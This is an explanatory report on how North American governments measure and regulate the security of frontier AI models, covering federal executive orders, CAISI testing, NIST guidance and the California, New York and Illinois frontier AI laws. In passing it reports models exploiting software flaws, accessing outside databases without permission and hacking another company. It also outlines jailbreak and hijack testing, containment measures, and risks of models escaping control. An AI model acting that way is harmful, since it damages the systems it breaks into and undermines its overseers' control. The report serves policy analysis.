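# Quantified security standards for frontier AI models in North America, and the voluntary commitments that stand in for them

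## What would a quantified security standard for an AI model be?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the best models that exist when it is developed, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. The companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

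Legislators need a more precise threshold than "most capable". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets it at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have over $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. US states and foreign governments still disagree on definitions and scope, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

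The security of these models became a public question largely because they can attack computers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. Even so, as of December 2026, no public rule in the United States, Canada or Mexico appears to set a numerical threshold for how secure a model must be. The rules contain many numbers, but they serve other purposes.

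### Capability, safeguards and protection

People use "security" for at least three different things in this field, and a good result on one tells you little about the others.

A model's capability is the set of attacks it can carry out itself. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its success rate on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. The testers put a 95% confidence interval around each score, which is good practice, but any rule would have to specify whether the score itself or the edge of the interval must meet the standard. A high score isn't necessarily a defect, since defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws. Developers therefore tend to treat capability as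 a trigger for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first compared company policies in 2024, and all of those policies used capability thresholds, the levels of ability above which a model needs these safeguards.

Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Testers measure safeguards by attacking the model. In a jailbreak, the tester words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In a hijack, the tester plants instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. The Carnegie Endowment notes that US government tests found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek far more vulnerable to both attacks than similar models from OpenAI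 and Anthropic. Such results depend heavily on how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried, so two laboratories could report very different figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

Protection covers the developer's own buildings, staff and networks, and includes guarding the weights against theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, lists 38 attack routes and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 defends against amateurs, and SL5 is meant for a developer that a nation state has made its priority target. The levels companies have actually reached are mostly guesswork. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, put most frontier laboratories between SL2 and SL3 and added that nobody states this publicly.

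The other part of protection is containment, the measures that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a strict list of permitted network connections, a monitored gateway for any remaining traffic, and a way to stop a model quickly. It also advises developers to assume that models will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

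A single "security score" would hide the differences between these properties, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. A developer can train strong refusals into a model and then lose the weights to a thief, who can train the refusals out. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so there is nothing to steal, but their capability and their resistance to hijacking still matter to everyone who uses them.

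### The five parts of a standard, in a car crash

A quantified standard needs a measure, a test procedure, a pass mark, a verifier and a consequence. The measure, test procedure and pass mark should be exact enough that two competent testers get the same result for the same product. The verifier and the consequence give a company a reason to care about that result.

American car safety rules have all five. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 covers the protection of occupants in a crash, and one of its measures is the head injury criterion, or HIC. Sensors in a dummy's head record acceleration in multiples of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. For an interval between two moments, t₁ and t₂, in seconds:

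HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

The laboratory looks for the interval of at most 15 milliseconds that gives the highest value. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent blow count for much more than a long, gentle one.

The test procedure fixes nearly everything that could vary. In one version, the car runs straight into a rigid barrier at up to 56 km/h (35 mph), with belted dummies the size of an average man in the front outer seats. The standard also specifies the type of dummy and how the sensor data is filtered.

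The highest passing score is 700, about what a head would reach under a steady 74 *g* for 15 milliseconds. Beltran (2015), a laboratory report for the government's consumer crash-rating programme, lists this limit beside the results for two dummies, 138.4 and 120.8. Older provisions of the same standard allowed 1,000, calculated over intervals of up to 36 milliseconds, so a regulator can start with one figure and revise it later.

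Car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no government inspector approves each new model. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys a selection of new cars from dealers each year and pays independent laboratories to test them, under a programme that dates from 1968. An apparent failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall. eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $27,874 per violation and counts each vehicle as a separate violation. The ceiling for a related series of violations is $139,356,994, which a manufacturer fined the maximum for each car would reach at about 5,000 cars.

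A quantified standard can allow companies to test their own products. Carmakers do this, but they test against a limit they didn't set, using a method that outsiders can repeat. An equivalent rule for AI safeguards might cap the share of dangerous requests that succeed under a fixed set of attacks and a fixed amount of attacker effort. The comparison is imperfect because a concrete barrier behaves the same way in every crash test, while human attackers invent new methods, so a model's score can go out of date even if the model stays the same. This is a reason to expect frequent revision of an AI standard, but it is much more debatable whether it is a reason to have no standard.

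### Laws, standards, guidance and promises

People discussing AI rules often use "standard" for anything from an act of Congress to a company blog post, and the differences between these matter most when someone breaks the rule.

| Form | Who writes it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The penalties in the statute, such as fines or a ban on sale |
| Regulation | An agency, using powers from a statute | Penalties under that statute |
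| Technical standard | Usually a body of experts, often from industry | Nothing by itself, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
| Official guidance | An agency | No direct penalty, though a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, alone or with others | Bad publicity, and legal trouble only where some other law applies |

In the car example, the statute is chapter 301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2023), which covers standard-setting and certification and prohibits selling vehicles that don't comply. Standard No. 208 is a regulation under it. The method for filtering the sensor data comes from SAE, an engineers' society, and has legal force only because the regulation incorporates it. NHTSA's step-by-step laboratory instructions are guidance, and the agency states that they "are not rules".

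AI has examples of each form except the crucial one, a regulation with a pass mark. The nearest thing to a technical standard for protecting weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary, preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the laboratories. Some of its requirements are easy to check. For instance, the network that holds the model must have no outside connection, and the encryption devices between sites must meet at least Level 3 of an existing federal standard. The overall aim is to plausibly thwart an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This is harder to verify because no laboratory can stage such an attack.

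The ten containment practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are official guidance and are also voluntary. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for frontier models, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025.

Some instruments don't fit neatly into the table. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies and doesn't usually create duties for private companies by itself. SB 53 is a statute, but it requires large developers to write, publish and implement their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so much of the detail comes from the companies it regulates.

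### The public bodies involved

Six public bodies, or groups of them, come up repeatedly:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and helps industry to write voluntary standards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST, tests frontier models by agreement with developers; since the government adopted the term "super intelligence" in autumn 2026, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
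- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's electronic intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as especially capable in cyber attack under a 2026 executive order.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53.
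- State attorneys general are the states' chief legal officers, who can take a company to court for breaking state law.

### What the existing numbers do

The figures in SB 53 mostly determine which developers the law covers and how much harm counts as catastrophic. They don't set how well a model must resist attack. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time would fall below California's computing threshold, despite their poor results against hijacking and jailbreaking. The threshold measures the size of a training run, which is at best a rough guide to danger. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the content of developers' disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but the law sets no figure for how much is enough.

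Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. California responded by deliberately letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. It is reasonable to gather evidence first, but the argument for doing so weakens as the evidence comes in.

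The federal government has come closest to a numerical line on capability. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified threshold of cyber capability. Crossing it leads only to a voluntary arrangement for early government access, and the order does not authorize compulsory licensing. A secret threshold also fails the requirement that two independent testers be able to reach the same verdict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also questions the choice of verifier, because the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it.

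A federal pass mark does not seem imminent either. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced the order in September 2026. NIST's guidance on evaluating "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a task, is still a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, finds "no common measuring stick" for AI, unlike for nuclear facilities, where each hazard category has its own required safeguards.

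An exception could emerge in government purchasing. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems that agencies may buy. A pass mark for those evaluations could matter a good deal commercially, but it would bind only companies that want to sell to the government. A developer could still release a failing model to everyone else.

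## Does the US federal government set a measured threshold?

The US federal government has set two thresholds for frontier models, but neither specifies how secure a model must be before the public can use it. In 2023, President Biden set a public threshold based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, and developers whose models exceeded it had to send the government a report. President Trump's 2026 threshold is secret and concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers whose models exceed it can choose to offer the government early access.

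### The computing threshold of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government demand information from industry.

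Computing operations are fairly easy to count. Two engineers with the same records should reach roughly the same total, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But crossing the threshold only triggered a reporting requirement. A developer whose model did badly in every red-team test would have complied fully by reporting those results.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

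### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The Trump administration returned to testing because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for public release because it was alarmingly good at finding serious software flaws. This led the White House to rethink its hands-off approach, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

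Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to design a process: the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The last two were to act through CISA and the NSA. Under the text in the Federal Register, a model would go through roughly these steps:

1. A developer with a model under development asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
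2. The government assesses the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmarking process and compares them with a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

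The order does not specify what happens between the third and fifth steps if the government dislikes what it finds. No clause defines a result that would delay a release or lists repairs that a developer would have to make.

The 30-day period ends with the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Much of the press coverage treats the two dates as the same. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days. The shorter period is easier for companies to accept, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it may be too short to identify every risk.

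The order is less clear about who decides whether a model is covered. It directs officials to determine the threshold and adds that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. Read strictly, this sentence gives the director authority over only the threshold, and a later clause leaves the decision on each model to "the Federal Government". The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both jobs, which seems more natural in practice because the NSA would hold the classified tests.

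Section 3 of the order doesn't authorize any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer can decline to take part. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that does take part and thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision.

### The framework of August 2026

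On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, adds that the three companies gave their feedback jointly. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare different versions of a model, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

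Staff from more companies went to Washington the next day to review the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms.

The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The framework itself is unclassified but still unpublished, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

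The framework's contents are known mostly from leaks. According to Axios' sources in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework.

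If "state-of-the-art" has its usual meaning, a model could be covered in August and fall outside the definition in November because a competitor had released a better one. The older model would still be just as capable of breaking into a hospital's network. A fixed score on a cyber benchmark wouldn't have this problem, but the leaked definition seems to add the relative test to whatever score the NSA uses.

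The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. One practical argument for the exclusion is that the process depends on a developer's wish to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the process "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But the exclusion depends on how a developer distributes a model and has little to do with what the model can do. Campus Technology expects it to become harder to defend as open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left American developers of open models out of the preview, so they had little chance to object.

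Several groups pressed for publication. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking how it would classify models, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. Stan describes a coalition of left and right that wanted the text released. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that federal agencies were also facing a lawsuit by early September. By then, the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the testing framework.

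The White House still hadn't released the testing framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There has been no sign of a release since, and it is hard to tell from outside whether any model has gone through the process. The administration's later announcements have been about other things, including a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that six AI companies signed in late September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Agencies' roles also seem unsettled. The order gives CISA a part in designing the process, but the agency was missing from the administration's newest AI security project in October (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

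### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that NIST now officially calls CAISSI, runs a separate set of tests under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and NIST renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

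Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what it can do when it isn't refusing. This is close to what someone who stole the weights could get it to do. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. Its founding members came from agencies including the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The agreements also allow classified testing, although NIST describes CAISI's own role as leading unclassified evaluations, focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

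None of this sets a score that a developer must reach. When NIST announced the May agreements, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official, argued that the centre should "define, and publish, what it's testing for". NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

The public record is also lopsided, because the recent assessments of named models on NIST's list of CAISI publications are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. CAISI can download the weights of these models and doesn't need anyone's permission to report what it finds. For American models, it depends on the developers for early access. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

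The government publishes figures mainly for models that its August framework excludes. The framework was designed for closed American models, but the government and the companies mostly keep those models' figures private. To compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Kimi K3 on the same federal test, a reader would probably have to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to release.

CAISI's limited capacity is a further problem. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News in November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics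 fear this could lead officials to soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

The same article reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. That seems too broad, because the centre's list includes a publication about GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, as well as the guidance on containment and the draft on uplift. The claim is more accurate for results on American models. In August, Congress began asking why reports on how safely certain systems performed had stopped appearing.

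### What NIST's guidance asks for

NIST also writes guidance on how to evaluate models. Its draft NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. It describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices, for voluntary adoption, meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. A quantified standard needs a reproducible test, so the draft could be useful groundwork for one. But the announcement doesn't mention a score that a model should reach.

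NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. The choice between the two measures could decide whether a model passes.

Suppose that a rule required extra safeguards for any model able to complete half of a certain kind of hacking task, and that a tester drew 100 such tasks at random. The model completes 45. If the rule concerns only those 100 tasks, the model is below the line, and repeated runs can settle any remaining doubt about its score. If the rule concerns hacking tasks of that kind in general, the tester also has to allow for the luck of the draw. The usual approximation for the standard error is

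√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 55%. The true rate could easily be above half. A tester could narrow the interval by using more tasks, but 400 tasks would only cut it to half the width, and good hacking tasks are expensive to build.

NIST's document suggests that evaluators consider a family of models called generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI model completes a task equal the model's ability plus a term for how easy that task is:

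log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness of the task

The easiness terms vary randomly across tasks, and the analyst estimates how much they vary. If the analyst specifies the model correctly, this can measure uncertainty more precisely than a plain average and show which tasks most affect the result, but a regulator still has to choose the limit.

NIST AI 800-1, which reached its second public draft in January 2025, is the main document on the risk that people will misuse a model to cause serious harm. It recommends that developers anticipate how someone might misuse a model, plan for this, guard against theft of the weights, measure the risk, and manage it before release. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the draft closely and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

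The government is also building test infrastructure. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a NIST programme from July 2026 that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Unpublished questions help because public ones may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score mainly reflects memorisation. The grades don't set a threshold unless someone chooses a pass mark, and nothing in NIST's guidance appears to do that.

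### The federal process as a standard

The table sets the federal arrangements against the five parts of a quantified standard.

| Part | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Computing operations in training | Cyber capability | Capabilities with national security risks, including cyber |
| Test procedure | The developer's own count | Classified | Mostly unpublished |
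| Pass mark | None; 10²⁶ operations triggered reporting | None known; a classified threshold triggers early access | None published |
| Verifier | The Commerce Department received reports | The NSA director, on the usual reading | CAISI |
| Consequence | A duty to report | None in the order for declining | Voluntary improvements |

Order 14409 comes closest to having all five parts, and its threshold may well be quantified. The NSA could have a precise list of tasks, a fixed time limit and a required success rate, so that two testers with security clearances would always agree. People without clearances can't check this, or tell whether the NSA applies the same figure to every developer or has changed it since August. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the developers may learn only part of the method.

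Besides being secret, the threshold measures only capability, not safeguards or protection. Those omissions were already causing problems when the White House finished the framework. Forlini notes that OpenAI had just confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A capability threshold might have flagged those models as dangerous, but it wouldn't have tested the containment meant to hold them.

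The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director's double role because it leaves no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. It also objects that "trusted partner" status, which gives some companies access to the most advanced models before everyone else, has no published criteria. The federation proposes bringing in outside research centres that already hold government contracts and don't depend on developers for money.

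The NSA probably has more experience with real cyber attacks than any other body that could do the job, and the order requires the director to consult other officials. But consultation within government is a weak check when all the participants answer to the same president. Car regulation also lets one agency write and enforce the standard, and this works fairly well because manufacturers and rival laboratories can repeat the tests.

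The Congressional Research Service looked at the order in July, before the framework was complete, and identified several other gaps:

- Major developers could decline to take part.
- The criteria for covered models could turn out to be too narrow.
- The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, or explain what resources the benchmarking will need and which organisations should do the technical work.
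- It relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that it leads.
- Federal systems would hold sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, which could attract attackers.

The framework may have dealt with some of these. The leaks suggest that it widened the gap in coverage by excluding open models and probably many smaller companies. Its logging and storage rules are at least an attempt to protect the models from theft, but outsiders can't judge how strict they are without the text.

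### The case for secrecy and voluntary rules

The best argument for secrecy is that criminals or hostile states could use a detailed, published test of offensive cyber skills to evaluate and improve their own systems. Campus Technology makes this argument and accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable. A published test is also easier to game, because a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold without much reducing what it can do in a real attack.

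These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide the rest. An agency could publish the kinds of task it uses, the time and computing power it allows, the success rate that makes a model "covered", and how to appeal, while keeping the tasks themselves classified. In August, the five senators similarly asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Developers would know the required success rate, so some risk of gaming would remain, but it is hard to train a model to fall slightly short on tasks that its developer has never seen.

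Campus Technology points out that a business that buys a model after federal review currently won't know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing, or how the model compares with others. The review may have made the model safer, but the buyer learns little from it.

The administration defends a voluntary approach mainly on grounds of speed and competition. The order's opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation", and the administration prefers to work with companies on security. Cooperation also has practical benefits. Companies have been handing over unreleased models with their safeguards removed, more than once to the same centre. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued in May that companies can't run national security evaluations alone and need governments' expertise. A law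 could compel access, but it might make companies less willing to share more than it requires.

How voluntary the arrangement is remains in dispute. The government can influence companies through contracts, research funding and export controls, and one person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies' wish to be in the government's "good graces". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the process is "voluntary" in name only. It cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to start GPT-5.6's release with a limited preview at the government's request.

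The think tank firmly opposes this president, and both episodes came before the framework was finished. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful. Still, the think tank has identified a real weakness in the defence of voluntary rules. If companies feel that they have to comply, they bear much of the burden of regulation without the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with it. The public doesn't get a measured threshold either. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

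## What do US state laws measure, and what must companies report?

The federal tests are voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, compares the same three states. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

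The New York amendments explain why the three laws look so similar. Hochul complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature responded by aligning the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using one "core regulatory template". The amended New York act is more specific than the original about who has to do what, but not about how secure a model has to be.

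### The numbers in the three laws

Most of these figures come from the statutory texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's maximum penalty comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
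|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Same | Same |
| Alternative test: property damage | More than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
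| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another agreed or stated schedule | Same | Same |
| In force | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
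| First annual state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The first two rows show who is covered. The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and therefore be a frontier model. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The sponsors of SB 53 had wanted a limit of $100 million but raised it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A start-up with little revenue therefore has far fewer duties than a large developer,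 even if the start-up's model is more dangerous.

The casualty and damage figures belong to the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of the following in the incident:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
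- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The laws' definitions exclude a lot. A hundred separate cyberattacks that each did $50 million of damage wouldn't count, despite costing $5 billion in total, because none would reach $1 billion alone. One enormous cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervised the model also seems to fall outside the second item, because a human was overseeing the model. The laws leave out risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

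More importantly, the definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. Two developers applying it honestly could read "foreseeable and material" very differently, one as a chance of one in a hundred per year and the other as one in a hundred thousand. A quantified limit on risk would need both numbers, but legislators left out the probability, which is harder to agree on.

The remaining figures are deadlines and fines. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clauses mention only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents, but there doesn't seem to be a fine for failing to do so.

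New York and Illinois also have a requirement somewhat like a licence. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the scheme's running costs. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and people to contact, but it doesn't have to include anything about the model.

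None of these numbers measures a model's security. In principle, a developer could release a model that refuses no dangerous request, keep the weights of its next one on a poorly protected server, and still comply with every figure in the table. To discourage this, the laws rely instead on a document that the developer writes itself.

### The developer writes its own thresholds

Each law requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, the legal name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

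1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
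6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that all of this actually happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The second topic matters most for a security standard. The statutes refer to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so the company chooses the number, the test behind it and whether to have one tier or several. New York's version is a little more demanding because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. This could make New York's frameworks longer, but the developer still decides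 where to set its threshold.

The topics include capability, safeguards and protection, but there are some gaps in protection. The seventh item covers only unreleased weights. No item is devoted to containing a model during testing, although a careful developer would probably discuss it under internal use. A developer must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that requirement doesn't oblige it to use them.

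All three laws require a developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois expressly cover a failure to do so. Without such a law, a developer that quietly ignores its own safety policy mostly risks embarrassment. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

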